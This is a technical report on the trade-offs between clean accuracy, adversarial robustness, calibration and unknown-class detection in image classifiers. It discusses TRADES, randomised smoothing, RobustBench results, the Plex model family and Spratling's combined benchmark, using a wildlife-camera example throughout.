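Natural error, $R_{nat}$, is the share of unaltered pictures that the network misclassifies. Boundary error, $R_{bdy}$, is the share that it classifies correctly but that lie close enough to another class for a permitted change to make it misclassify them. The wildlife camera misclassified 100 of its 1,000 test pictures before the attack and another 500 because of it, so its natural error is 10%, its boundary error 50% and its robust error 60%.

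TRADES trains on a sum with one term for each part:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f_\theta(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, so the second term penalises the network when its probabilities for the altered picture differ from those for the original. This term doesn't use the correct label, so unlabelled pictures can contribute to it. The engineer chooses the weight $\beta$.

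In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tried three weights on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which merges some ImageNet classes into broad groups such as dogs and birds. The table gives percent accuracy on clean (unaltered) and attacked pictures.

| $\beta$ | CIFAR-10, clean / attacked | Restricted ImageNet, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0 / 43.7 | 92.3 / 79.9 |
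| 3 | 85.6 / 46.6 | 90.8 / 82.3 |
| 6 | 84.5 / 48.6 | 88.9 / 82.1 |

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 5 points higher with the largest weight than with the smallest, and clean accuracy was half a point lower. On Restricted ImageNet, raising the weight from 3 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by nearly 2 points and did not improve robust accuracy.

### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives up some convenience in return for proof. As Montasser and colleagues describe it, the system adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most copies still fall where the classifier answered "badger" before. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the answer can't change while the perturbation's Euclidean length stays below

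$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big],$$

where $p_A$ is the probability of the most common answer, $p_B$ that of the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ the probit transform. Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, and 97.7% of noisy copies come out as "badger" and 2.3% as "fox". The probits are 2 and −2, so the radius is 0.5. In practice the system has to estimate the probabilities from a large sample of copies, which makes every answer slow, and the guarantee holds with a stated confidence.

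The classifier also has to recognise noisy pictures. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the animal, so this method reduces accuracy too.

The guarantee also depends on how the perturbation's size is measured. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8 steps gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74, but a radius of 0.5 covers a change of only 2.3 steps to every value. Certified figures for Euclidean length therefore can't be compared with figures for the 8-step limit, and an engineer has to decide in advance which kind of tampering to guard against.

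### What the best networks score

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues rank published defences by a common test, AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn and has no settings that an author could choose badly. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool. These are some of the ranking's CIFAR-10 entries for the 8-step limit.

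| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| TRADES, 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Larger network, 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| The same larger network with extra training pictures | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| MixedNUTS, 2024, an ordinary and a robust network combined | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

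The last row has the best robust accuracy in the ranking, and its clean accuracy is only 1.1 points below that of the ordinary network. This gap understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the ordinary network in the table is smaller and has an older design, and good ordinary networks now do far better on CIFAR-10.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks with that of ordinary networks. On average, the robust networks scored 12.0 points below the best ordinary network, which scores 99.5%, and 7.6 points below ordinary networks with the same or a similar design. For the ten most robust networks, the gap to the best ordinary network was still 5.9 points. The matched comparison may understate the loss in accuracy, because many of the robust networks had extra training data that their ordinary counterparts lacked. On CIFAR-100,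 which has 100 classes, the average matched gap was 17.5 points.

Newer methods still lose clean accuracy in exchange for robustness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) presents an addition to existing defences that raises robust accuracy, but reports a modest loss of clean accuracy as a common trade-off.

Whether the loss of accuracy is worth accepting depends on how often someone attacks. If the choice is between the networks in the first and last rows of the table, the robust one names more pictures correctly once attackers have altered 1.5% of them. Against an ordinary network with 99.5% clean accuracy that also fails on every attacked picture, the break-even point is 7.3%. In a reserve where one developer tampers with a few files a year, the share of altered pictures is well below either figure, though those few could still matter disproportionately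 if the decision on whether he may build depends on them.

### A case where the price is unavoidable

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were generally easier to attack. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved that for some data no training method can avoid this tradeoff, even with unlimited examples.

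Their example has one strong feature and many weak ones. In a wildlife version with invented details, the strong feature is a facial stripe, recorded as +1 or −1, which indicates the right species in 95% of pictures. The 3,600 weak features are details such as tiny differences in fur texture. Each averages 0.05 for badgers and −0.05 for foxes, with a standard deviation of 1, so on its own it is little better than a coin toss. But the average of all 3,600 has a standard deviation of only 1/60, and its sign indicates the right species 99.9% of the time. A classifier therefore needs the weak features to exceed 95% accuracy.

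Now an attacker may change every feature by 0.1. This hardly affects the stripe, but it moves the average of each weak feature from 0.05 to −0.05, or the reverse, so all the weak features point to the wrong species.

A classifier with 99% accuracy makes 100 mistakes on 10,000 pictures. It is most robust if all 100 fall among the 500 pictures with a misleading stripe. It then follows the weak features in 400 of those 500 pictures, or 80%, and the stripe in the other 20%. The attack makes the 9,500 pictures with a correct stripe look just like those 500, so the classifier follows the weak features and misclassifies 80% of them.

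| | Pictures | Right before attack | Right after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe points to the right species | 9,500 | 9,500 | 1,900 |
| Stripe points to the wrong species | 500 | 400 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,900 | 1,900 |

Robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and the classifier's ordinary error rate is $\delta$, robust accuracy can't exceed

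$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p=0.95$ the fraction is 19. A classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy can therefore have at most 76% robust accuracy, and this limit falls to zero as ordinary accuracy rises to 100%. A classifier that relies on the stripe alone gets 95% with or without an attack.

The theorem shows that such data can exist, but photographs may not be like this. Tsipras and colleagues did find, however, that an ordinary linear classifier of handwritten digits gave weight to many weak features, while a robust one did not.

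### Are real classes far enough apart?

Yang and colleagues measured how far apart pictures from different classes are, defining the distance between two pictures as the largest difference in any single colour value. The 8-step limit uses the same measure. In CIFAR-10's training set, the closest two pictures from different classes are 54 steps apart, so an attacker who can change each value by at most 8 steps can't move either picture even halfway to the other.

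Yang and colleagues proved that when classes have such a gap, a classifier exists that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. It measures the distance from the input to each class and picks the nearest. A horse image altered by 8 steps is at most 8 steps from the horses and at least 46 from everything else, so the classifier still labels it "horse". Tsipras and colleagues' example has no such gap, because the stripe sometimes indicates the wrong species and the weak features of the two species overlap. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off comes from current training methods and isn't inherent in image classification.

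The proof offers limited reassurance because its perfect classifier requires knowledge of every possible picture of a horse, whereas a real one learns from 50,000 training pictures of ten classes. The largest of the 3,072 differences between two photographs is also likely to be big for almost any pair, including two of the same horse, so a wide gap between classes is little evidence of how easy they are to learn. The paper acknowledges that measurements on a finite dataset don't establish perfect accuracy on all the pictures that could occur.

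Its account of what goes wrong in training is better supported. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified about 93% of attacked training pictures but only 43.5% of attacked test pictures, so it had largely memorised the answers. Dropout, a standard remedy, switches off random parts of the network during training. Adding it to TRADES on a collection of street-view digits raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%.

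More data also helps. In the RobustBench table, extra training images raised the larger network's clean accuracy by 5.8 points and its robust accuracy by 8.7. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their record network on 500 million samples, most of them images generated by another model. A network they trained only on generated images still reached 93.3% clean and 71.7% robust accuracy.

More data raised both clean and robust accuracy, so the loss of clean accuracy isn't fixed. But data also helps ordinary networks, and with enough of it they can overtake robust ones in clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on handwritten digits when there were few training examples and reduced it when there were many. Nobody has shown that robustness at the 8-step limit on CIFAR-10 requires a loss of clean accuracy, but every network trained for it so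 far has had one.

### Goldstein's sphere

Another argument for inevitability uses only geometry. In a talk summarised by the National Academies, Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland imagined a sphere of radius 1, with class A on one half and class B on the other, and an attacker who can move any point by 0.1.

On an ordinary sphere, only a thin band of A along the border is close to B. With more dimensions, more of the surface lies near the border. A typical point on a unit sphere in $n$ dimensions is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ from the plane that separates the halves, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and about 0.03 for 1,000.

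| Dimensions | Class B and the band within reach, as a share of the sphere | Share of class A within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 10% |
| 100 | 84% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The published summary of the talk gives 55%, 84% and 99.8%. The first two are shares of the whole sphere, but the third is correct only as a share of class A. This error doesn't affect the conclusion that in 1,000 dimensions an attacker can change the label of almost any point in A. A theorem from 1951 shows that no other way of dividing the sphere into equal halves resists the attack better.

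Goldstein warned against applying this result directly to photographs, which aren't spread evenly over a sphere. When he enlarged images of handwritten digits, which adds dimensions without changing what the images show, they became no easier to attack. Their vulnerability depended on how complex they were. He thought the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable was badly posed, since the answer depends on the size limit on the perturbation and how one measures size, but he believed that robustness has limits no defence can escape.

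### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated such a limit for CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality, and fitted formulas to the loss. For perfectly realistic training pictures, one of these formulas is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains. It corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Getting there would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. The record network needed a little over $10^{21}$.

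The formulas were useful in the range the team could test. They indicated that the previous record holder was too large for its training budget, and a network less than a third of its size then scored 71.6%, compared with 70.7% for the record holder. The ceiling is far less certain, because estimating it requires extending the curve by about nine powers of ten, and the curve covers one family of networks and one training method.

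To see what might cause the predicted ceiling, three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that the record network had misclassified. They judged 727 of them invalid, meaning that too few of the four could recognise the original class. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the attack had made the picture look like a different class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Assuming people would classify all the other pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the full test would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%.

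The study was small, with three colleagues looking at tiny pictures, but it shows a problem with Yang and colleagues' perfect classifier. An altered picture of a horse can look like a dog to people while remaining far from every dog picture in the dataset. The perfect classifier would label it a horse, and that label would count as correct in robust accuracy.

A model is excessively insensitive when it ignores changes that alter the class. Suppose the size limit on changes is twenty pixels, and a distant polecat's throat covers that many. Painting those pixels cream gives the animal a pine marten's throat patch, and any ranger would now call it a marten. A network that provably ignores every change within the limit must still classify it as a polecat. It must also classify a real marten at that distance as a polecat if the rest of the picture is the same. A larger size limit is therefore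 safer only as long as no permitted change alters what the picture shows.

### Fog, unknown animals and new tasks

Adversarial training makes a network more resistant to tampering but can make it much less accurate in fog. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with the heaviest artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, and the three adversarially trained ones between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across all types of corruption. Fog seems to be an exception because it weakens the broad contrasts in a picture, and adversarially trained networks rely more on these contrasts and less on fine detail. For a reserve on a foggy moor, this could be a bigger problem than the loss of clean accuracy.

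Adversarial training may also make a network worse at detecting unknown classes. Vaze and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers detected them better, and adversarial training lowers accuracy, although their finding was for ordinary training. A network that has learned to allow for an attack on every picture may also be less confident about clean ones, which would leave a smaller difference in confidence between badgers and raccoon dogs.

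An attacker can also target the detector. He can make a raccoon dog look familiar, so the system logs it as a badger, or make a badger look unfamiliar, so the system rejects it. Robust accuracy doesn't measure either kind of error. Boult's team used LOTS, the feature-matching attack that got past OpenMax, to show how easily the first kind of attack can work. OpenMax measures familiarity by distance in feature space, so it can't detect an input whose features match those of a familiar one. In a face recognition test, twelve attackers tried to impersonate every person on file and succeeded more than 99% of the time. Boult said that adversarial training against LOTS had improved neither accuracy nor robustness, however much of it his team did.

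Abstention helps only partly. Montasser and colleagues describe an earlier method that keeps errors rare on arbitrary test inputs by declining to answer, but it may decline most of them if an attacker chose them. In the reserve, the system would reject altered badger pictures instead of labelling them as foxes. The developer would still get the low badger count they want, unless a ranger checks the rejected pictures.

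Adversarial training may help with new tasks. Tsipras and colleagues examined which pixels most affect a network's answer. In ordinary networks these pixels looked like noise, whereas in robust ones they followed edges and other visible parts of the object. Such features could plausibly be useful beyond the original classes, and Croce and colleagues list transfer learning among the applications of robust networks.

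However, robust features don't protect the new labels. Goldstein described an attack on linear probing, the common practice of training only a new last layer. The attacker imperceptibly alters a picture of a frog until its features match those of a particular airplane picture. An annotator correctly labels the altered picture "frog", and after training the classifier calls the airplane a frog, even though the airplane's picture is unaltered. One altered frog picture can be enough, but when the whole network was retrained, Goldstein needed about 50 for a success rate of around 70%.

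### Why each defence needs its own attack

A defence can look strong because it removes the gradient that the usual attack relies on. Suppose engineers round every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classification. Values of 100 and 101 both become 96, so a tiny change has no effect on the loss. The zero gradient gives projected gradient descent no information about how to change the image, and robust accuracy appears to equal clean accuracy.

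An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating the gradient, then push values over the rounding thresholds. For example, raising 100 to 105 changes the rounded value from 96 to 112. The defence turns a change of 5 steps into one of 16, so it may make the network easier to fool. Researchers call an attack tailored to the defence an adaptive attack. Tsipras and colleagues noted in 2018 that many published defences had failed against later attacks.

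RobustBench therefore accepts only defences that have generally non-zero gradients, always give the same answer to the same input, and run no search of their own while answering. Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules and come without a proof of robustness often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network much more robust. Even an accepted network's score depends on the attack used. In a demonstration on 50 pictures, one network scored 58% under ordinary projected gradient descent and 52% after two stronger attacks.

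Testers can also check for warning signs first. An attack with access to the network's gradients should do at least as well as one without it, so if the attack without access does better, the defence is probably masking the gradients. *Auto-ART* (2026) automates this comparison and other checks, then runs the main attacks under several measures of perturbation size.

Standard attacks can still overestimate the robustness of a network that passes all these checks. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the features of an already robust network. Using AutoAttack results, Bunzel reports a robust accuracy of 75.3% for it, which would make it the most robust CIFAR-10 network. RobustBench lists it second, at 73.1%. To provide the best available estimate, RobustBench also includes results from adaptive attacks. An attack designed for MeanSparse therefore probably accounts for the difference.

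## One model family built for many properties at once: Plex

Outlier exposure, full fine-tuning and adversarial training each improve one property but somewhat worsen another. Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022), a team from Google and the University of Oxford, tried to build a single family of models, Plex, that would do well on many properties at once. In *PLEX*, they argued that methods for rejecting unknown classes often made models worse at other tasks, and that nobody knew how far progress on one task carried over to the rest.

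### Ten types of task

The team called a model reliable if it works consistently across real-world settings. They divided reliability into three areas and chose ten types of task to measure them.

| Area | Types of task |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Calibration; abstention; unknown detection; matching how people disagree about a label |
| Robust generalisation | Performance on familiar data; on covariate-shifted data; on rare or unseen subgroups |
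| Adaptation | Active learning; few-shot learning; calibration and unknown detection after few-shot learning |

The tasks used 40 datasets of pictures and text, 14 for fine-tuning and 26 for testing under shift. Engineers fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each of the 14, but were not supposed to customise it for individual tasks. They had to use the same probabilities to name a badger, reject a raccoon dog and choose which picture to label next.

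"Adaptation" here means learning from labels. The covariate-shift tests measure a model that stays fixed during use, so they don't cover adapting to a new hospital by learning from its unlabelled slides.

None of the ten types includes adversarial perturbation. The "natural adversarial examples" in one dataset, ImageNet-A, are difficult but unaltered photographs. Two other datasets test whether answers stay correct across neighbouring frames of a video. Nobody searches for a harmful change in any of these tests, so the rangers couldn't learn from them whether the developer's altered files would fool Plex.

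### The base model and its ensemble layers

ViT-Plex starts from the Vision Transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and processes them together. T5-Plex starts from T5, a language model that turns one piece of text into another. Each comes in three sizes, with up to 325 million weights for ViT-Plex and 880 million for T5-Plex. The base model is meant to learn broadly useful features from up to 4 billion web pictures or hundreds of gigabytes of English text.

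The first addition imitates an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose probabilities are averaged:

$$\hat p(y|x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}p(y|x,\theta_i).$$

Here $k$ is the number of networks and $\theta_i$ the weights of network $i$. Suppose three networks trained only on foxes and badgers are given an image of a raccoon dog, and their probabilities for "badger" are 0.90, 0.15 and 0.75 (the numbers are invented). Each network gives its top answer a probability of at least 0.75, but the average for badger is only 0.60, low enough to reject. For a real badger the probabilities might be 0.95, 0.90 and 0.94, which average 0.93. Averaging can also correct a mistake that only one network makes, but not one that all the networks share.

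Ensembles can improve several properties at once. Tran and colleagues rescaled their measures to run from 0 to 100 and averaged them into a reliability score. An ensemble of four separately pretrained Vision Transformers scored 88.5, compared with 86.0 for a single model, and improved in all three areas. When the four models shared their pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning, the gains in prediction and uncertainty were much smaller.

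The drawback is the computation, since four networks take four times as much to train and run. BatchEnsemble, which Plex uses instead, gives every member the same weight matrix $W$ and a cheap adjustment of its own:

$$W_i=W\circ r_i s_i^{\top}.$$

The list $r_i$ has one multiplier for each row, and $s_i$ has one for each column. Suppose $W$ has rows (2, 1) and (3, 4), with row multipliers 1 and 2 and column multipliers 1 and 0.5. The member's rows are then (2, 0.5) and (6, 4). A 1,024 by 4,096 layer has about 4.2 million weights, and each member adds only 5,120 multipliers. Plex normally uses this design in the last two blocks of the network.

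### Two ways to represent uncertainty in the last layer

ViT-Plex replaces the ordinary last layer with a heteroscedastic one to account for labels being more ambiguous in some pictures than in others. The new layer uses a normal distribution over logits instead of one fixed logit per class. In a simplified example, an ordinary layer gives "marten" a logit 2 higher than "polecat", which means a probability of 0.88. If the picture was taken at dusk and the difference is equally likely to be 0 or 4, the average probability is 0.74.

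T5-Plex uses a Gaussian process layer, which is meant to reduce confidence far from the training examples. It converts an input's features into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$ and calculates the variance of the logit as

$$\mathrm{var}(x)=\phi(x)^{\top}(I+\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi(x).$$

The matrix $\Phi$ holds such a list for each training example, and $I$ is the identity matrix. If all 99 training examples have the list (1, 0), a new input with that list has a variance of 1/100. An input with the list (0, 1), which resembles none of them, has a variance of 1.

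### From pretraining to testing

1. The team pretrained the vision models with the ensemble layers already in place. For language, they took Google's existing T5 models to save computation.
2. They fine-tuned each model on a dataset's labelled examples. At this stage they added the new last layer and, for language, the ensemble layers. Few-shot and active learning used much smaller sets of labels.
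3. They tested the result on familiar data and, where available, on shifted data and unknown classes.

### What Plex gained over the plain models

The table compares large Plex models with plain ones of the same size. In the first two rows, the model has to identify the service and what the user wants from requests to a chatbot. The row on corrupted pictures comes from *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), a later Google paper that includes Plex for comparison. Unknown detection uses maximum softmax probability.

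| Test | Plain model | Plex |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, familiar requests | 93.1% | 94.4% |
| Accuracy, rare types of request | 84.3% | 87.1% |
| Accuracy, corrupted ImageNet pictures | 70.1% | 71.3% |
| AUROC, CIFAR-10 known, CIFAR-100 unknown | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| AUROC, CIFAR-100 known, CIFAR-10 unknown | 92.9% | 95.4% |
| AUROC, ImageNet known, pictures of places unknown | 82.8% | 83.1% |

Most of these gains are small, but calibration improved more. On the corrupted pictures, calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) fell from 5 points to 2.

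In few-shot learning, the choice of model changed average accuracy by 1 to 2 points across nine datasets, and the ensemble version was among the best. With at least five pictures per ImageNet class, training the whole network gave 2 to 3 points more accuracy than training only a new last layer. But Tran and colleagues measured few-shot accuracy only on familiar data, so their experiment couldn't detect the drop in accuracy on shifted data that Kumar and colleagues found after full fine-tuning. Few-shot calibration remained poor for every model.

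In the team's active learning tests, margin sampling matched the best accuracy of random choice with 37.5% fewer labels on CIFAR-10, 35.9% fewer on ImageNet and 10.3% fewer on Places365, a collection of scenes. Without pretraining, it saved no labels. Tran and Lakshminarayanan (2022), in *Towards Reliability in Deep Learning Systems*, add that, with far fewer labels, Plex outperformed an earlier pretrained method that reached 63% on ImageNet with 100,000 labels. The pools came from standard datasets, so the results don't show how well margin sampling would work on a wildlife camera's images of sheep and umbrellas.

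### Scale or added layers?

The active learning experiment compares Plex with and without pretraining, so it shows the value of pretraining, not the added layers. For other tasks, Tran and colleagues ran ablations, which remove or change one part of the model at a time. They ranked the versions on 139 measures for vision and 54 for language. Every addition to the vision models improved the average ranking, and the full combination came first in both fields.

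Size made a bigger difference. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the unknown ones, the small, base and large versions of ViT-Plex had AUROCs of 86.4%, 90.6% and 95.4%. The plain large model scored 92.9%, higher than the base version of Plex. Moving up one size took about four times as much computation, and a single larger model tended to beat an ensemble of four smaller ones.

More pretraining data helped too, though less. With ten labelled pictures per class, accuracy on ImageNet levelled off at 73.0% after pretraining on 300 million pictures and reached 74.6% after pretraining on 4 billion. The kind of data also mattered. On average across the few-shot datasets, models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, did better than those pretrained on the web collection, which was over ten times larger. But the web collection gave better results after fine-tuning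 on all of ImageNet's labels.

The ensemble layers worked best when present from the start of pretraining. On ImageNet, adding them only at fine-tuning gave worse results on all three measures the team checked. If this also holds for language, T5-Plex received them too late to benefit fully. The last layers, by contrast, worked about as well when added only at fine-tuning.

Models that fitted their pretraining images better also had higher overall reliability scores, with a correlation of 0.98. For the uncertainty area alone, the correlation was 0.76. Unknown detection was closely tied to pretraining performance, but calibration was not. The result for unknown detection agrees with Vaze and colleagues' finding that better classifiers detect unknowns better. The models also differed in size and training data, so the correlation doesn't show that a better fit caused the higher reliability scores.

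Newer evidence on language models is mixed. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares results on the same benchmark before and after fine-tuning. On HellaSwag, the correlation between accuracy before and after fine-tuning was 0.99. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, it was −0.34 for models with 240 million weights and 0.53 for those with a billion. These results are a reason not to rely on such a prediction for a single task, though they don't directly test Plex's claim, which concerns pretraining loss and averages over many tasks.

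### Losses hidden by the average

The reliability score weights every measure equally, so small gains on many measures can offset a large loss on one. Plex's detailed results include several losses that the average hides.

HANS tests whether a model wrongly assumes that one sentence follows from another because they share words. The base version of T5-Plex scored 78.8 on it, against 74.9 for the plain model, but the large version did worse than its plain counterpart, at 80.3 against 81.7. Google's announcement had presented Plex as robust to spurious cues. Large T5-Plex also did slightly worse than the plain model at recognising toxic comments from a new source, scoring 81.6 against 82.3, while averaging several runs of the plain model with dropout scored 83.7. On retina scans, the best networks trained from scratch beat Plex on familiar data, but Plex did better on scans from another country.

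Sometimes the added parts conflicted. For chatbot requests that closely resembled known ones but asked for something unsupported, the plain language model's AUROC was 87.7%. Ensemble layers raised it to 90.9%, but adding the Gaussian process layer lowered it to 89.0%.

A more serious conflict is that Plex does not benefit from maximum logit, a detection score that helps the plain model. On ImageNet, switching from maximum softmax probability to maximum logit raised the plain model's AUROC from 82.8% to 88.0% but left Plex's at 83.1%. The two scores also tied for every other vision model with ensemble or heteroscedastic layers, probably because these models average probabilities, which discards the overall size of the logits that maximum logit uses. Entropy raised Plex's AUROC to 85.7%, still below the plain model's 88.0% with maximum logit.

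With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, Mahalanobis distance brought the plain model to 98.2% and Plex to 98.4%, so most of Plex's advantage disappeared. The rule against customising models for each task makes the comparison fair, but the comparison then doesn't show how much a plain model can gain from a better score. A ranger who only wants to reject raccoon dogs would do better to try another score before adding new layers.

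### What later work kept and replaced

The strongest challenge to Plex's design concerns its ensemble layers. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on clean pictures, heavily corrupted pictures, and street-view digits, which served as unknown inputs. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Accuracy, clean / corrupted | Calibration error, corrupted | AUROC, unknown digits |
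|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1 / 55.8 | 32.3 | 89.3 |
| Dropout | 93.6 / 57.8 | 25.1 | 88.4 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8 / 54.7 | 30.8 | 88.8 |
| Full ensemble | 95.2 / 57.5 | 20.6 | 92.4 |

The full ensemble improved on the single network in every column, but BatchEnsemble performed much like a single network. BatchEnsemble's members hardly disagreed, and in a separate experiment on handwritten digits their weights were almost identical. If all the members confidently mistake a raccoon dog for a badger, averaging their nearly identical predictions can't lower the confidence in "badger".

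This casts doubt on the explanation that Plex's ensemble layers help because their members give different answers. It doesn't refute Plex's ablations, which used much larger pretrained models. Zamyatin and colleagues did not test transformers, and they attribute the better results in the original BatchEnsemble paper largely to larger networks and longer training.

A much larger network can outperform Plex without the additions. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* reports that its plain network reached 83.7% accuracy on corrupted ImageNet pictures, 12 points above Plex, and an AUROC of 88% on pictures of places. The network's calibration error was 1 point. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, since the larger network also cuts pictures into finer patches, and it doesn't show whether Plex's layers would improve a network of that size.

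Researchers have applied the idea of averaging several models to low-rank adapters (LoRA), small matrices trained alongside a pretrained model's fixed weights. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) describes LoRA-Ensemble, which improves calibration by averaging several independently trained adapters. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a single adapter and randomly switches off parts of it. The paper reports better calibration with no loss of reasoning accuracy.

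A real ensemble isn't always the better choice, even here. *BaLoRA* (Coscia, Löwe and Welling, 2026) adds input-dependent noise to a single adapter. On a task predicting an electronic property of porous materials, its uncertainty estimates tracked the model's errors more closely than those of an ensemble of adapters. *UAT-LITE* (2026) changes how a language model processes text while answering. It cut calibration error by about 32% on average, but covers only models derived from BERT, an older design.

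These newer methods mainly address calibration, so their results can't replace Plex's wider set of tests. The rangers could try an ensemble with little compute by training several adapters on one pretrained model. They should first check how often the adapters disagree about raccoon dogs, because the adapters would share their pretraining, and ensembles that did so gained much less in Plex's experiments.

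## Measuring the properties together on the same classifiers

The tests for Plex left out tampering, and most papers on a single property leave out much more. In *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2023; peer-reviewed version in *Neural Networks*, 2025), Spratling argues that researchers nearly always study one kind of robustness at a time, so they don't notice when a gain in one causes a loss in another. Some earlier studies combined several tests, but they generally used a different metric for each type of data, which makes the results hard to add up or compare.

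### A perfect detector that names animals at random

The AUROC and the false-positive rate measure only whether a system accepts known inputs and rejects unknown ones. As Spratling points out, a system could do this perfectly and then assign random labels to everything it accepts. The table compares such a system with the wildlife camera from the start of this report, on the same 1,000 pictures of known species and 200 of unknown ones.

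| Outcome | Camera with threshold | Perfect detector, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Known species, right name | 880 | 50 |
| Known species, wrong name | 70 | 950 |
| Known species, rejected | 50 | 0 |
| Unknown species, given a known name | 80 | 0 |
| Unknown species, rejected | 120 | 200 |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 0% |

The second system has an AUROC of 1 but fills the log with wrong labels. Some papers on unknown detection also report closed-set accuracy, but they measure it before the threshold rejects any inputs, so it doesn't show how the whole system would perform.

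Spratling also objects to how papers set thresholds. If a paper treats unknown inputs as the positive class and sets the threshold to catch 95% of them, the threshold changes with each collection of unknowns. Some papers even tune the detector's other settings separately for each collection. But a ranger has to choose one threshold without knowing which unknowns will appear, such as a raccoon dog or an umbrella.

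### One threshold and one metric

The benchmark's metric comes from Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*. They argued that a system should reject exactly those inputs that it would otherwise label wrongly, whether or not the class is known. They counted the errors, and Spratling counts the successes, calling the result the detection accuracy rate:

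$$\mathrm{DAR}=\frac{\text{accepted with the right label}+\text{rejected, but would have had a wrong label}}{\text{all inputs}}.$$

Any label is wrong for an unknown class, so rejecting an unknown input always counts as a success. The camera would have misnamed 30 of the 50 known animals it rejected, so those 30 rejections also count as successes. Its DAR is (880 + 30)/1,000, or 91%, on known species and 120/200, or 60%, on unknown species. The system with random names gets 5% on known species and 100% on unknown species.

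Under this definition, rejecting an image of a badger in fog is also correct if the classifier would have labelled it a fox, and an error if the classifier would have labelled it correctly.

For each network, Spratling sets one threshold on the maximum softmax probability, so that the network accepts 95% of the unaltered test pictures that it classifies correctly. For the camera, that would mean accepting 855 of 900. The same threshold then applies to five types of data. These are the ones for networks trained on CIFAR-10:

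| Type | Test pictures |
|---|---|
| Clean | The standard test set |
| Corrupted | The same pictures with artificial noise, blur, weather and other damage |
| Adversarial | The same pictures after AutoAttack, once with the 8-step limit and once with a limit on Euclidean length |
| Novel class | Textures, street-view digits and the classes of CIFAR-100 |
| Unrecognisable | Shuffled pixels, random blobs, random noise, and pictures scrambled by another method |

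The overall score is the plain average of the five results. Averaging by type keeps a benchmark with many collections of unknowns from favouring networks that reject many inputs.

### Five ways to train the same network

Spratling first trained a small network architecture on CIFAR-10 with five methods, three times each. The second method in the table adds random noise to the training pictures. PixMix mixes them with fractal images, and RegMixup trains on blends of two pictures as well as the originals. All figures are DAR in percent.

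| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Adversarial | Novel class | Unrecognisable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.2 | 80.9 | 3.6 | 74.6 | 62.6 | 63.0 |
| Random noise | 89.2 | 84.9 | 29.6 | 51.9 | 56.3 | 62.4 |
| Adversarial training | 85.5 | 80.3 | 68.6 | 49.8 | 13.3 | 59.5 |
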